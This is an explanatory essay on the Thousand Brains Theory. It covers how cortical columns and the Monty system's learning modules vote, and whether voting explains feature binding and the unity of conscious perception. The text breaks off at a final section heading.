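# Voting among cortical-column models and the unity of conscious perception

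## What has to be explained when perception is called unified?

A person who picks up a cup of coffee sees and feels it at the same time. Light from the rim and light from the handle fall on different parts of the retina, and each fingertip touches a different part of the cup. Different patches of the neocortex (the folded outer layer of the brain, which carries out much of perception, language and thought) respond to these inputs. Yet the person experiences one cup, and there seems to be one perceiver who experiences it. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the unity of perception, or the unity of consciousness.

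The Thousand Brains Theory, an account of the neocortex by the engineer and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins and colleagues, proposes that the brain has a great many models of the cup, each in its own small patch of cortex, and no master model. According to the theory, the person perceives whatever those models agree on.

### The Thousand Brains Theory

The theory starts from the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle's argument that all regions of the neocortex are fundamentally alike. A visual region differs from a touch region mostly in the input it receives. The repeating unit is the cortical column, a small patch of neocortex that runs through its full depth. *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) gives columns a diameter of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 mm, and *Hawkins’s Thousand-Brain Remembered Modeling*, Closer To Truth's encyclopedia-style entry on the theory, puts their number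 in a human brain at about 150,000. The borders between columns are generally not visible under a microscope, and the column is partly a convenient way of talking about the cortex.

Mountcastle's idea did not explain what one column could do that, repeated often enough, would account for everything from touch to mathematics. In *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) proposed that each column learns models of complete objects. For example, as the tip of the index finger moves over a cup, a column that receives its input senses a smooth curve, then an edge, then the join of the handle. These sensations alone would fit many objects, but in their account the column also tracks where on the cup the fingertip is, using cells that resemble grid cells. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that track an animal's position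 in a room. They keep working in the dark because a copy of each movement command updates them. If the column pairs every sensation with a location, then after enough movements it has a model of the whole cup, including parts the finger is not touching now. A column that receives input from a small patch of the retina learns a visual model in the same way.

Grid cells are well documented in the entorhinal cortex, but the evidence for them in the neocortex is more limited. Researchers have found grid-like signals in brain scans of prefrontal and parietal areas, and more direct evidence in recordings from single cells in the human frontal cortex. The theory depends on every column containing such cells, which is still a proposal.

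In the more familiar view of the cortex, early regions detect simple features, later regions combine them, and a complete object appears only near the top of the hierarchy. Hawkins and colleagues instead propose that there are models of complete objects at every level. No column can learn every object, but any familiar object will have hundreds of models, probably thousands. They accept that no single model of the cup covers both how it looks and how it feels, because visual columns have visual models and touch columns have tactile ones. The columns reach a consensus by voting. Roughly, each sends signals over long-range connections that bias the others towards the objects its own evidence supports. In the 2025 paper, Hawkins and colleagues credit these connections with uniting the senses into a "singular percept".

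Engineers now build AI systems on the same plan. The first is Monty, which Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins describe in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024). Its counterpart to a column is the learning module, which can recognise objects by itself and exchange information with other modules. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) gave the first quantitative results for Monty, on the perception of three-dimensional objects. A column system is any AI system built from many column-like object models that vote. Conclusions about unity in the brain as the theory describes it therefore also bear on these systems.

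### Four kinds of unity

"Unity" refers to several things here, and explaining one may not explain the others. Most of the distinctions below come from *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003), with slightly different labels.

*Feature binding* joins separately processed features into one object. The blue and the curve belong to the cup, while the white belongs to the saucer. Bayne and Chalmers call the result objectual unity and point out that it does not require a real object. Someone who hallucinates a red book still experiences the redness and the rectangular shape as belonging to the same thing.

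*Scene binding* joins objects, and the contributions of different senses, into one scene. For example, the cup appears to the left of the book, and the warmth in the palm seems to come from the object in view. Bayne and Chalmers would count a seen car and its heard engine as objectually unified if the listener experiences the noise as the car's. But in their example of a failure, something odd about the surroundings makes the noise seem to come from behind, so nothing in the experience ties it to the car. Because this failure is spatial, it gives a reason to treat joining across the senses as part of building a scene.

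*Access unity* concerns whether a person can use contents together. A person has access to a content if it is available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of action. Suppose someone has access to P ("there is a cup here") and to Q ("my head hurts"). The two are access-unified if the conjunction P∧Q is also available, so that the person can report both together or reason from both.

*Phenomenal unity* is about experience itself. There is something it is like to see the cup and something it is like to have the headache. If the two experiences are phenomenally unified, there is also something it is like to have them together, and this joint experience includes the other two. A subject who is in state A and in state B is trivially in both, but it is a further claim that being in both is itself an experience. The philosopher Susan Hurley considered the possibility of partial unity,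 in which two experiences are each unified with a third but not with each other. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that this is incoherent. They also defend the thesis that all of a subject's experiences at one time must be unified, but only as plausible.

Access unity can fail where phenomenal unity seems to survive. Bayne and Chalmers's main case is George Sperling's 1960 experiment, in which people briefly saw three rows of four letters. When a tone sounded afterwards to tell them which row to report, they got about 3.3 of its four letters right, whichever row it was. When Sperling asked for all twelve letters, they managed about 4.5. So each row seems to have been available, but not the whole grid. Bayne and Chalmers acknowledge that people may instead have access to the whole grid for a moment, until the act of reporting destroys it. On either reading, there seems to be no reason to deny that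 people had a single experience of looking at the grid, however hazy its details, so the limit on what they could report is poor evidence that their experience was divided.

For column systems, the more important gap is between feature binding and phenomenal unity. Suppose a robot has a camera and a touch-sensitive gripper. It assigns blue, curved and handled to one object and white and flat to another, picks up the right one by its handle, and prints "blue cup" when asked what it is holding. By any behavioural standard, feature binding has succeeded. Phenomenal unity could still be missing, either because the robot has no experience at all or because each module has its own small experience and there is nothing it is like to have them together. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, take the second possibility seriously for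 brains too. They consider it conceivable that separate, parallel experiences could accompany exactly the same information processing as one whole experience. The possibility is more natural in a column system than in most machines, because each module already has a complete model of the cup and can recognise it on its own.

Even if human consciousness is less unified than people suppose, some unity still has to be explained. As Percy and Gómez-Emilsson point out, anyone who has ever experienced two words at the same time has had an experience with more than one part.

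### The binding problem

The classic binding problem is how a brain keeps track of which features belong together. Von der Malsburg, in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, explains it with a toy system that Frank Rosenblatt devised. One of its four cells fires for a triangle anywhere in view, one for a square anywhere in view, one for any object in the upper half of the visual field, and one for any object in the lower half. If the system is shown a triangle and a square, one above the other, all four cells fire whichever shape is on top. A fifth cell, wired to detect "square on top" by responding when the square cell and the upper-half cell are both active, therefore fires in both cases. The system registers every feature but not which shape is in which position. Von der Malsburg calls this the "superposition catastrophe", and people make errors of the same type when they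 see a display too briefly.

Dedicating a cell to every combination of features would solve this problem but require too many cells. With ten shapes, ten colours and a hundred positions, 120 cells are enough to register the features separately, but registering every combination takes 10,000. Adding texture or movement would increase that number further. Von der Malsburg is also sceptical of the extreme version, a single "pontifical" cell whose firing settles the animal's decision, because someone would have to explain how the brain creates such a cell and gives it that power.

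*The Binding Problem* (Treisman, 1996) lists two other candidates, spatial attention and synchronised firing. In Treisman's own feature integration theory, early vision analyses colour and shape in parallel streams, and attention to a location then joins the features there. The main evidence, which *Attention and binding in visual working memory* summarises, comes from visual search. People quickly find a target that differs from everything around it in one feature, but finding a blue square among red squares and blue triangles takes slow, item-by-item checking. The case for synchrony is weaker. *Beyond binding* (Scholte and de Haan, 2025) argues that synchronised firing at 30 to 70 cycles a second is too weak to link neurons more than a few millimetres apart.

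Scholte and de Haan also suspect that the whole problem is an artefact of theory. Many visual neurons respond to several features jointly, and artificial neural networks see well without a separate binding step, so perhaps the brain never separates the features. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies with cases in which people bind features wrongly. In one display, each colour of dot is paired with a direction of movement in the centre, and the pairing is reversed in the periphery. People who look near the centre can see the central pairing everywhere. This error is hard to explain if vision never has to attach movements to colours, so it seems to support Arnold's view that some binding takes place. Arnold concedes, though, that the problem may not be quite the one earlier researchers had in mind.

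The hardest part of the problem for the Thousand Brains Theory is combining features across columns. Within a column, each feature arrives paired with a location on the object, which is close to Treisman's answer. But suppose the visual columns register that the cup is blue and the touch columns register that it is warm. All of them vote for "cup", but agreeing on "cup" does not combine the colour with the warmth. In a design with a hub, a component through which content must pass to reach the rest of the system, the hub is an obvious place to look for that combination. The theory has no such place. Perhaps no one place needs to combine them, and it is enough that speech and movement can draw on both sets of columns, but that would still need a mechanism. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that columns must vote on more than an object's identity, including its orientation and the relative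 positions of their sensor patches, but leave this for further study.

### What theories of consciousness require

Even a full solution to that problem might explain only how the brain uses its information. Revonsuo, in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, observes that some versions of the binding problem don't mention consciousness, while others are directly about experience. Solving the versions about experience requires a theory of consciousness, and two well-known theories include specific requirements about unity.

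Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of its specialised parts at once. The unity this requires is that of a shared workspace with limited capacity. Many contents compete to enter it, and the winner reaches every part.

Integrated information theory begins with experience, which *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) describes as a structured whole. For example, someone who sees a hand on a book experiences the hand, the book and the relation between them together. The theory therefore requires the physical system behind an experience to be a whole too, with causal powers that exceed those of its parts taken separately.

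The workspace requirement is closest to access unity, and integrated information theory's requirement is aimed at phenomenal unity. A column system could conceivably meet either requirement without the other.

Hawkins has written about consciousness, chiefly in the 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. According to Closer To Truth, he thinks voting explains why perception is whole even though the input to the cortex is patchy, and he identifies awareness with the continuous storing and recalling of the brain's recent states. On that view, a machine that models the world and remembers its own states in this way would be conscious. But most writing on column systems is about intelligence, including how they learn, how fast they recognise a cup and how they cope with noise. Much of what anyone can say about their consciousness therefore comes from applying the conditions set by theories of consciousness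 to a design built for another purpose.

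## How do the columns vote, and what do they tell each other?

Whether a column system could meet either requirement depends on what information passes between its columns. The theory has no separate component that counts the columns' votes. Its developers have worked out the exchange in detail twice, first in a simulated network of neurons (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017) and later in the algorithm that Monty runs. Monty's modules send each other much more information than the simulated neurons do.

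### Voting between simulated neurons

Someone who touches a coffee cup with one fingertip, without seeing it, usually needs several touches to recognise it, but a single grasp with five fingers is often enough. Hawkins and colleagues wanted a network that could recognise objects either way, with one column for each fingertip.

Every column in the model has an input layer and an output layer. The input layer represents a feature at a location on the object, such as a curved edge near the top, so its activity changes whenever the finger moves. The output layer represents the object, and its activity stays the same while the finger explores that object. It has 4,096 cells, about 40 of which represent any one object. When the column learns a new object, it selects those cells more or less at random and links them to each combination of feature and location it senses on the object.

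One touch often fits several objects. In the paper's example, the finger first touches a feature that a cube and a wedge share. The output layer then activates the cells for both objects, a state that Hawkins and colleagues call a union. The second touch finds a feature that only the cube has, and the wedge's cells stop firing. More cells are active when more objects remain possible, with roughly 80 active for two candidates and 120 for three. If the model is right, neuroscientists should see activity in the output layers of real cortex become sparser as an animal explores a familiar object.

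Columns influence each other through lateral connections between their output layers. These connections carry modulatory input, which brings an output cell closer to firing but can't make it fire without driving input from the input layer below. When several cells have enough driving input, those with the most modulatory input fire first and inhibit the others.

Suppose the evidence in column 1 fits objects A and B, while the evidence in column 2 fits B and C. Column 1 starts with its A and B cells active, and column 2 starts with its B and C cells active. At the next step, the B cells in column 1 receive support from each other and from the B cells in column 2, while the A cells receive support only from each other. Each column keeps roughly its 40 best-supported cells active, so in column 1 the B cells stay active and the A cells become inactive. In column 2, the B cells stay active and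 the C cells become inactive for the same reason. Both columns have settled on B, although neither had enough evidence to do so alone.

Object C never becomes a candidate in column 1. The C cells in column 2 send signals to the C cells in column 1, but the cells in column 1 stay silent because they have no driving input. In this model, votes can help a column choose among the objects that its own evidence allows, but they can't add a new candidate. It seems to follow that a column with clear evidence for A should stay with A even if all its neighbours favour B.

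The same mechanism works within a single column over time, so a column uses evidence from its own earlier touches much as it uses evidence from a neighbour. If the first touch fits A or B and the second fits B or C, the cells still active from the first touch favour B over C.

### What the simulations found

Hawkins and colleagues trained the network on up to 500 invented objects. Each object had ten features drawn from a library of between 5 and 30, so most features appeared on many objects and one touch by one column could not identify an object. In the run they illustrate, a network with one column identified the object after 11 sensations, and a network with three columns did so after 4. All three columns sense at each step, so the three-column network used 12 observations, about as many as the single column. In that run, at least, voting made recognition faster without reducing the number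 of observations needed.

With 100 learned objects, the average number of sensations needed to recognise an object also fell quickly as Hawkins and colleagues added columns, and it eventually reached one. *Hypothesis for voting in output layer cells*, a post on the forum of Numenta, the company where all three researchers worked, reports that a re-implementation called HTM-scheme also converged faster with three columns. One column could recognise about 400 objects without error, and adding columns raised that limit only slightly.

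The network had no overall answer to score, so Hawkins and colleagues scored each column separately. A column was right if its active cells overlapped with its own stored pattern for the correct object by more than 30 cells, and with no other pattern by that much. The network passed only if every column was right. Without voting, extra columns would have made this test harder, because the result would have depended on the slowest column. The speed-up is therefore good evidence that the lateral connections help the columns recognize the object.

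They also compared the network with an ideal observer, a program that stores every feature and location of every object and then finds the best match to everything sensed so far. The ideal observer did only slightly better than the network when it was given as many observations per step as the network had columns. A central store of all the raw evidence would therefore have improved the network's performance very little on this task. This is a point in favour of doing without a hub, at least when the only task is to identify the object.

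The simulation made the task easier, though, by giving every column its correct location on the object, in coordinates that did not depend on the object's orientation. Working out that location is arguably the hardest part of the problem, and in 2017 Hawkins and colleagues could not yet explain how a column would do it. The output cells represent only the object's identity, so the votes leave out where each finger is on the object. Two columns could agree on "cup" even if their fingers felt its parts in an impossible arrangement, such as a rim directly below a base.

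The simulations also presented one object at a time. Hawkins and colleagues say the columns could handle two objects if one part of the sensory surface touched the first and another part touched the second. But they suspect the network would settle on one interpretation or the other if the index and ring fingers touched one object while the thumb and middle finger touched another.

It is also unclear how many connections voting needs. In the simulations that varied the number of columns, every column received input from every other. Three columns need six one-way links for this, but the 150,000 columns of a human neocortex would need about 22 billion, each made of many nerve fibres. Hawkins claims in *A Thousand Brains* that links to a small, randomly chosen subset of columns are enough. The forum user markNZed, in *Paper referenced in A Thousand Brains*, quotes the passage and asks which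 published paper it refers to. The 2017 results on the number of columns don't test this claim, because those networks had every link. Distance also limits voting in the 2017 model. Lateral connections in the primary visual cortex can span a small printed letter, but if the letter fills much of the view, its parts are too far apart for those columns to combine, and a higher region with a wider view has to recognise it.

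### How Monty's modules vote

Monty keeps the general plan of the theory but uses explicit geometry instead of simulated neurons, which is how it handles the positions that the 2017 model left out. Besides the learning modules, *Thousand-Brains Systems* describes sensor modules, which turn raw input into a standard message, and a motor system, which moves the sensors.

A visual sensor module receives a 64-by-64-pixel image patch with depth and sends a message about the single point at its centre. The message contains the point's location, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour and curvature. All sensor modules use the same body-centred coordinate system for locations. A learning module's model of an object is a set of such points, stored in the object's own coordinates.

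To recognise an object, the learning module keeps a list of hypotheses, sometimes thousands. Each consists of an object, its rotation, the sensor's possible current location on it, and a score for the evidence so far. For example, a hypothesis with a score of 3.1 might be that the object is the mug, turned a quarter-circle to the left, and that the sensor is on the rim opposite the handle. At the first observation, every stored point on every known object is a possible location. For each point, the module finds the rotation of the object that would line up the stored surface with the sensed one. After each movement, it shifts all the locations accordingly and compares the sensor's reading with the prediction of each hypothesis.

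Shape counts for more than colour in this check. A surface that faces the wrong way lowers a hypothesis's score. A matching colour raises the score, but a wrong colour doesn't lower it. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module*, a page of Monty's documentation, gives an example in which a sensor touches the red, rounded part of a cylinder, moves up, and then moves right onto a blue part. Under the scoring rule, the colour at that last point raises the score of a hypothesis that predicts blue but doesn't change the score of one that predicts red, which remains a candidate.

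Everything up to this point happens inside one module. When Monty has several, each sends votes to all the others, as follows.

1. Monty takes the displacement d from the sender's sensor to the receiver's sensor, in body coordinates.
2. For each hypothesis, the sender converts d into the object's coordinates by undoing the hypothesised rotation R. It adds the result to its own hypothesised location x, which gives x̂ = x + R⁻¹d. If the hypothesis is correct, x̂ is where the receiver's sensor must be on the object.
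3. The sender scales its evidence scores to between -1 and 1 and sends only the better-supported hypotheses. Raw scores grow as observations accumulate, so the scaling puts modules with long and short histories on a similar footing.
4. The receiver looks for its own hypotheses about the same object that lie close to x̂ and raises their scores, by more the closer they are. In the version that *The Thousand Brains Project* describes, it adds an average of the incoming votes, weighted by distance.

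An example with invented numbers shows what the shift in step 2 does. A mug is 10 cm tall and has a radius of 4 cm. In the mug's own coordinates, the first axis points from the centre towards the handle, the third points up, and the outermost point of the handle is at (7, 0, 5). The sender's fingertip is on the rim opposite the handle, at (-4, 0, 10). The receiver's fingertip is 11 cm further along the body's second axis and 5 cm lower, so d = (0, 11, -5).

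The sender's best hypothesis is that the mug is turned 90 degrees, so its handle points along the body's second axis. Undoing that rotation changes d into (11, 0, -5). Then x̂ = (-4, 0, 10) + (11, 0, -5) = (7, 0, 5), which is on the handle. The vote is therefore a prediction that the other finger is on the handle if this is the mug and it is turned this way.

Suppose the receiver has sensed a handle that could belong to the mug or to a jug. Its score is 2.3 for the jug and 2.0 for the mug at (7, 0, 5). If the sender's vote for the mug has a scaled score of 0.8 and the receiver adds all of it, the mug's score rises to 2.8 and overtakes the jug's. The sender has sensed only a rim, which may have fitted a bowl as well as the mug, and the receiver's vote would raise its score for the mug too. This is the earlier case in which one column has narrowed the object to A or B and another to B or C,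 with positions added.

The sender may also have a weaker hypothesis that the mug is not turned at all. Then d is unchanged and x̂ is (-4, 11, 5), a point in empty space nearly 8 cm outside the wall of the mug. The receiver has no hypothesis there, so the vote has no effect. Monty's modules reinforce each other only if their hypotheses match on how the parts fit together as well as on the name of the object. Monty updates d as the sensors move, so sensors that move separately, such as fingers on two different hands, could also vote.

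In one respect a vote in Monty is stronger than a vote between the simulated neurons, where lateral input could never make a cell fire without driving input from the column's own sensor. As *Thousand-Brains Systems* describes Monty's algorithm, votes and sensations add to the same score. In principle, enough votes could apparently raise the score of a hypothesis that has little support from the module's own sensor. Later observations could lower it again if the surface had the wrong orientation for that hypothesis.

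### Does voting make Monty faster?

The main voting experiment in *Thousand-Brains Systems* used a simulator and the YCB set of 77 household objects, including a mug, a fork and a sugar box. Monty first learned each object from 14 viewing angles. It then had to identify the object and its orientation from new angles, with noise added to its sensor readings. The sensors formed a small grid that moved together, like neighbouring patches of a retina, and each had its own learning module. One configuration had eight sensors, with all eight modules linked to one another.

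As the number of modules grew, Monty needed significantly fewer steps to reach an answer, and its accuracy stayed roughly level. So voting seems to speed up recognition in Monty too. Its accuracy does not depend on voting, because a single learning module can recognise objects if it is allowed enough movements. In the experiments reported before those on voting, Monty reached 98.6% accuracy on all 77 objects at familiar angles, and 88.1% with both new angles and noise.

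The speed result is harder to interpret than it looks because of how a run ends. A module finishes when its best hypothesis leads every other by a set margin. For a symmetrical object, it can also finish once it has found that several orientations are indistinguishable. Monty as a whole stops once k modules have finished, and in this experiment k was 2 regardless of the number of modules.

With k fixed, adding modules would make Monty stop sooner even if they never voted. Suppose k is two and each module, without voting, has an independent one-in-five chance of finishing within 20 steps. With two modules, the chance that both finish is 4%. With eight, the chance that at least two finish is about 50%. Neighbouring patches on the same object are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller, but some of the measured gain may still come from the stopping rule. Comparing eight modules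 that vote with eight that don't, under the same rule, would show how much of the gain comes from voting. The 2017 simulations are cleaner evidence of voting's effect because they required every column to be right.

Under this rule, a run can also end without consensus. If two of eight modules have finished, the other six may still be undecided or favour something else. *The Thousand Brains Project* gives an example in which one of five modules disagrees with the other four. The experimenters, rather than Monty's modules, choose the number k so that they can measure speed and accuracy. A robot that keeps interacting with its surroundings would not need runs with a fixed end, and *Thousand-Brains Systems* predicts that such uses will relax this requirement. The robot would then need another way to decide when to act on its modules' opinions.

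### Choosing one movement

Monty already has one way of doing this for sensor movements, because a sensor can only go to one place at a time even when the modules have different hypotheses about an object.

Each learning module can propose a goal location and orientation for the sensor. In one policy that *Thousand-Brains Systems* tests, the module takes its two leading candidates, lines up their models, and finds the point on the first that is furthest from anything on the second. If the candidates are a mug and a soup can, that point is on the handle. The module then proposes moving there, because what the sensor finds will probably rule out one of the two. For a finger-like sensor on difficult objects, this policy reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28 and raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4%.

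If several modules propose goals, the motor system uses the goal from the module with the highest confidence. Confidence is the score of the module's best hypothesis divided by the number of observations it has received. For example, a module with a score of 12 after 10 observations (1.2) beats one with a score of 15 after 20 observations (0.75). The motor system doesn't average the goals or check which object is the best hypothesis for most modules, so a module in the minority can determine where the sensor goes next.

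Movement, unlike recognition, has a point at which one module's output is chosen over all the others. That output is only a place to look, and the motor system receives it without the object model it was based on. In the design the 2025 paper describes, the other modules are affected through what their own sensors report after the movement.

### No component counts the votes

Modules send their votes to one another, and each receiver uses them to adjust its own scores. The code that ends a run counts finished modules, but it doesn't add up their votes or pass a result back to them. In *Trying to understand voting process*, a thread on the project's forum, one reply suggests thinking of voting as a way for a column to receive information from the others. A "master" column could add up the votes, but that alone would not help the individual modules reach their own conclusions sooner. An earlier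 reply says that links between all modules may suit small systems, but that larger ones would probably need to restrict communication to the modules with the most relevant information.

*Embodied Object Representation Learning and Recognition* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does count votes. It was also inspired by the Thousand Brains Theory, but it has a separate neural network for each of 26 household objects. Every network receives the same image and estimates how likely it is that the image shows its own object. At each step, the system adds each network's estimate to a running total for that object. An "other" category receives a fixed half-vote at each step, so it wins if no network is consistently confident. From a single image, the system was right about 87% of the time on the 26 known objects and 7 unfamiliar ones.

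In that design, the running totals are the answer. The networks don't receive these totals, so the totals don't affect their estimates. If an engineer deleted the totals, the system would still have 26 separate estimates but no overall answer. Monty has no such totals, and its answer exists only as similar conclusions in several modules, each of which reached its own using information from the others.

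### Private codes and shared labels

In both versions, votes carry a module's conclusions but not the sensations behind them. A module that has sensed blue may conclude that the object is a mug, and its vote gives the mug's identity, orientation and location, and the strength of support for that conclusion, but not the color. *The Thousand Brains Project* describes a design in which the receiver gets neither the sender's sensed features nor its models, so it has to interpret the vote with a model of its own.

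The neural columns and Monty differ most in how this works. In the 2017 model, each column has its own code. The 40 or so cells that stand for the cup in column 1 have nothing in common with those that stand for it in column 2, because each column recruited its cells separately. There are around 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 cells from 4,096, so two columns would practically never arrive at the same pattern by chance. The columns can still vote because they learn which patterns go together. When both sense the cup during learning, the active cells in each column form connections to those in the other, and later activity in either column supports the matching pattern in the other.

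Under this arrangement, no signal represents "cup" across the whole network. The arrangement also limits what the columns can vote on. If two columns learned the cup on different occasions, both could recognize it, but no connections would link their patterns. They would have to sense the cup together before either could help the other.

Voting in Monty instead relies on all modules using the same identifier for the same object. *Generalize Voting to Associative Connections*, another page of the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, describes this as a form of supervision. During supervised training, the experimenters give every module the object's label, such as "mug", and its true orientation. If the modules learned without labels, each would create its own identifiers, and they would have to learn which ones belong together. The page says that the brain faces this problem too, and that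 the project still has to build this kind of learning into Monty.

The simulated neurons learn to use each other's signals without shared labels, but they can only agree on what the object is. Monty's modules can also agree on its orientation and each sensor's location on it, but only because they share labels and a body-centred coordinate system. A brain's columns would have to agree on all of this using codes that differ from column to column. A column would need to learn which cells in another column correspond to its own cells for a cup, and how that match changes as the cup turns and the fingers move. Neither the 2017 simulations nor the 2025 experiments show a system doing that.

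The difference also affects voting across the senses. Because Monty's votes contain no colours or textures, a module that learns from a camera could in theory vote with one that learns from touch, as long as they share a label and coordinates. *Thousand-Brains Systems* makes this point but leaves the demonstration to future work. All its experiments used camera-like sensors with depth. Even the finger-like agent, which followed surfaces closely, also sensed colour. The experiments presented one stationary object at a time, so they did not test voting on objects seen together, such as a cup on a saucer.

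## Does the vote bind features, senses and objects into one percept?

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins claims that voting solves the binding problem, which goes well beyond what these experiments could test.

### Hawkins's argument

Hawkins thinks the binding problem rests on the mistaken assumption that the brain has a single model of each object. If it did, the look, feel and sound of a coffee cup would all have to converge on one model, and neuroscientists would have to find where. But the long-range connections of the neocortex run in every direction instead of converging. He proposes that columns have complete models of their own, so no part of the brain has to assemble the pieces. The retina has a blind spot and far more receptors at its centre than at its edge, so the cortex receives a distorted patchwork. On his account, no region rebuilds a picture from this patchwork either, and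 the holes in the retina matter no more than the gaps between a person's fingers when touching an object.

His analogy is five people who arrive blindfolded at different places in an unknown town, each with maps of many towns. One takes off the blindfold, sees a library and finds six towns with libraries on the maps. Another sees a rose garden and finds three towns with rose gardens. When all five compare their lists of possible towns, only one town is on every list. This works even if one person can only hear and two can only touch, as long as their maps show what they would hear or feel. Visual and tactile columns could settle on "cup" in the same way, without having any sensation in common.

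*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025), the revised version of *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, makes the same claim for the brain's lateral connections. Voting would also explain why someone who sees a cup expects a certain feel before touching it.

Voting is a good answer to one version of the binding problem because it explains how inputs that never meet can lead to the same conclusion. But the earlier difficulty with the blue, warm cup remains, because the five people agree only on the name of the town and don't share what each has seen or heard.

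The shared name could still work as an index. If someone asks whether the blue thing is warm, the visual columns can supply "the blue thing is the cup" and the touch columns can supply "the cup is warm", so a further process could combine the two. This fails if two identical blue cups are on the table and only one is warm, because both are "cup". To distinguish them, the vote has to include where each cup is. Hawkins suspects that some columns share the relative positions of their sensors. He introduces this as a way to recognise objects faster, but it seems to be needed for binding as well.

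### What reaches awareness

Hawkins also uses voting to explain what people are aware of. While someone looks at a cup, the voting cells form a stable pattern across thousands of columns, and the activity of the other cells changes with every eye movement. Hawkins proposes that the stable pattern spreads to areas that can put it into words or store it in short-term memory, while the changing activity stays inside its column, so people can't report or remember it. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that people consciously perceive only the vote, which he says includes the object's position, such as a water bottle being about two feet away.

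This plausibly explains why the world looks steady. The eyes jump about three times a second, but people don't see the world jump, so a signal that stays the same across the jumps is a natural candidate for what they see. It is harder to believe that they perceive only that signal. Someone who runs a finger along a cup feels one stable cup, but also feels the smooth wall, then the rim, then a chip in the glaze. If the vote covers only what the object is and where it is, it leaves out the chip and the cup's exact shade of blue in the evening light.

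Hawkins could reply that the columns vote on the chip once a person attends to it. But they would then have to stop voting on the cup, and people don't seem to stop perceiving the cup when they notice the chip. The theory would need some columns to represent the cup while others represent the chip, which its hierarchical connections might allow.

His argument is also mainly about access. It gives a reason why only some brain activity is available for speech and memory, but it doesn't explain why a person experiences the available contents together. A commenter in *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a thread on Numenta's forum, adds that columns have no common ballot. Each column receives the others' signals as context for its own inputs, and "voting" is an observer's description of what follows. If so, the outcome is a pattern across many columns, with no separate result for anyone to be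 aware of.

### Do early sensory regions represent whole objects?

Columns in different senses can vote with each other only if they represent something in common. The primary visual cortex (V1) and the primary touch cortex (S1) are usually thought to represent simple features such as edges. Hawkins and colleagues argue that such features are too weakly correlated across the senses for one to predict another, whereas the sight of a cup does predict the feel of one. Their account of how the senses combine in V1 and S1 therefore depends on these regions representing whole objects.

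Part of their evidence is that V1, S1 and the primary auditory cortex connect directly with each other in both directions. These connections make little sense in a strict hierarchy, but they would make sense if the columns at both ends had models of the same objects. However, the connections might instead link simple features that match across the senses, such as a corner of a box that someone can both see and feel. They might also signal only that something is happening at a certain place or moment, which would help a person connect a flash with a bang.

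The details of these connections also fit poorly with the theory. Hawkins and colleagues propose that cells in layer 3 of the neocortex represent which object a column is sensing, while cells in layer 6 represent the sensor's location and orientation relative to it. They describe voting as an exchange between layer 3 cells, but they also report that the connections between primary sensory regions can start in layer 6 and end in layers 1 and 6. Layer 3 cells have branches that reach up into layer 1, so they could receive these signals, but the signals would apparently be about location or orientation. The 2019 version of the theory offers one possible solution, because it gives every object its own set of location codes, so a signal about location would also identify the object. This would be a different kind of vote from the one Hawkins and colleagues simulated.

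Their other main evidence comes from border ownership cells in V1 and V2, the second visual region. Such a cell responds to an edge more strongly when the object is on one side of it than on the other. For example, it may respond more strongly to the left edge of one square than to an identical edge on the right of another. The part of the image that drives the cell directly looks the same in both cases, so the cell must also receive information about the larger shape. The usual explanation is feedback from higher regions, which receive input from more of the image. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the effect appears too quickly for feedback alone to explain it.

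Even if Hawkins and colleagues are right about the timing, a cell could signal which side of an edge belongs to an object without any model of what the object is. Rotating the object would be a stronger test. If V1 columns have models of familiar objects, a border ownership cell should keep responding to its place on the object as the object turns, even though the edge's orientation on the retina changes. They find some support for this in a 2021 experiment by Franken and Reynolds, but acknowledge that the squares it used were too symmetrical to settle the question.

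Researchers have also decoded information about objects from early sensory regions. In one case, activity in the early touch cortex revealed what category of object a person was looking at. This shows that information about seen objects reaches the touch cortex, which any account of voting across the senses needs. It doesn't show that columns there have their own models of the objects, because feedback could produce the same result, and brain scans are generally too slow to separate a region's first response from later feedback. Switching off an animal's higher visual regions and checking whether V1 could still distinguish familiar objects would be more informative. Until someone does this, feedback seems the safer explanation for most of these findings, although the speed of the border ownership response favours the theory.

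### A logo on a cup

Voting can't attach a logo to the cup it is printed on. Some columns should represent the logo and others the cup, and a vote between them would only make the two compete. In the theory, hierarchical connections link the logo to the cup by representing one complete object as part of another.

In 2019, Hawkins and colleagues proposed that the brain could store the arrangement as a single displacement, which converts any point in the cup's coordinates into the matching point in the logo's. The brain could then reuse what it had already learned about the logo's letters and graphic. But a single displacement can't describe a logo that bends in the middle or grows larger towards one end, and people can learn such a logo in a few glances. Hawkins and colleagues now propose that the brain learns the arrangement one location at a time.

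The new mechanism uses two columns that receive input from the same patch of the retina, one in a lower region and one in a higher region. The lower column recognises the logo and sends its identity to the higher column, which recognises the cup and stores that identity as a feature at the current location on the cup. The higher column sends back a prediction of which part of the logo is at that location.

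The columns also need the angle between the two objects. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the thalamus, a structure beneath the cortex through which most sensory input passes, calculates this angle by subtraction. If the logo is at 90 degrees to the eye and the cup is at 20, the logo is at 70 degrees to the cup. If the person tilts their head by 10 degrees, both angles change by the same amount and the difference stays at 70 degrees.

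This ties the logo to the cup, because the higher column's model now has an entry for the logo. But the lower column sends up only the logo's identity and keeps the detailed model of its letters. Information about the decorated cup is therefore spread over at least two columns, with connections that lead from one part to the rest. Hawkins and colleagues have no detailed account of how the thalamus would calculate the relative angle, and they say computational models have yet to test how columns learn composite objects.

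### Can columns agree on every attribute but not on the object?

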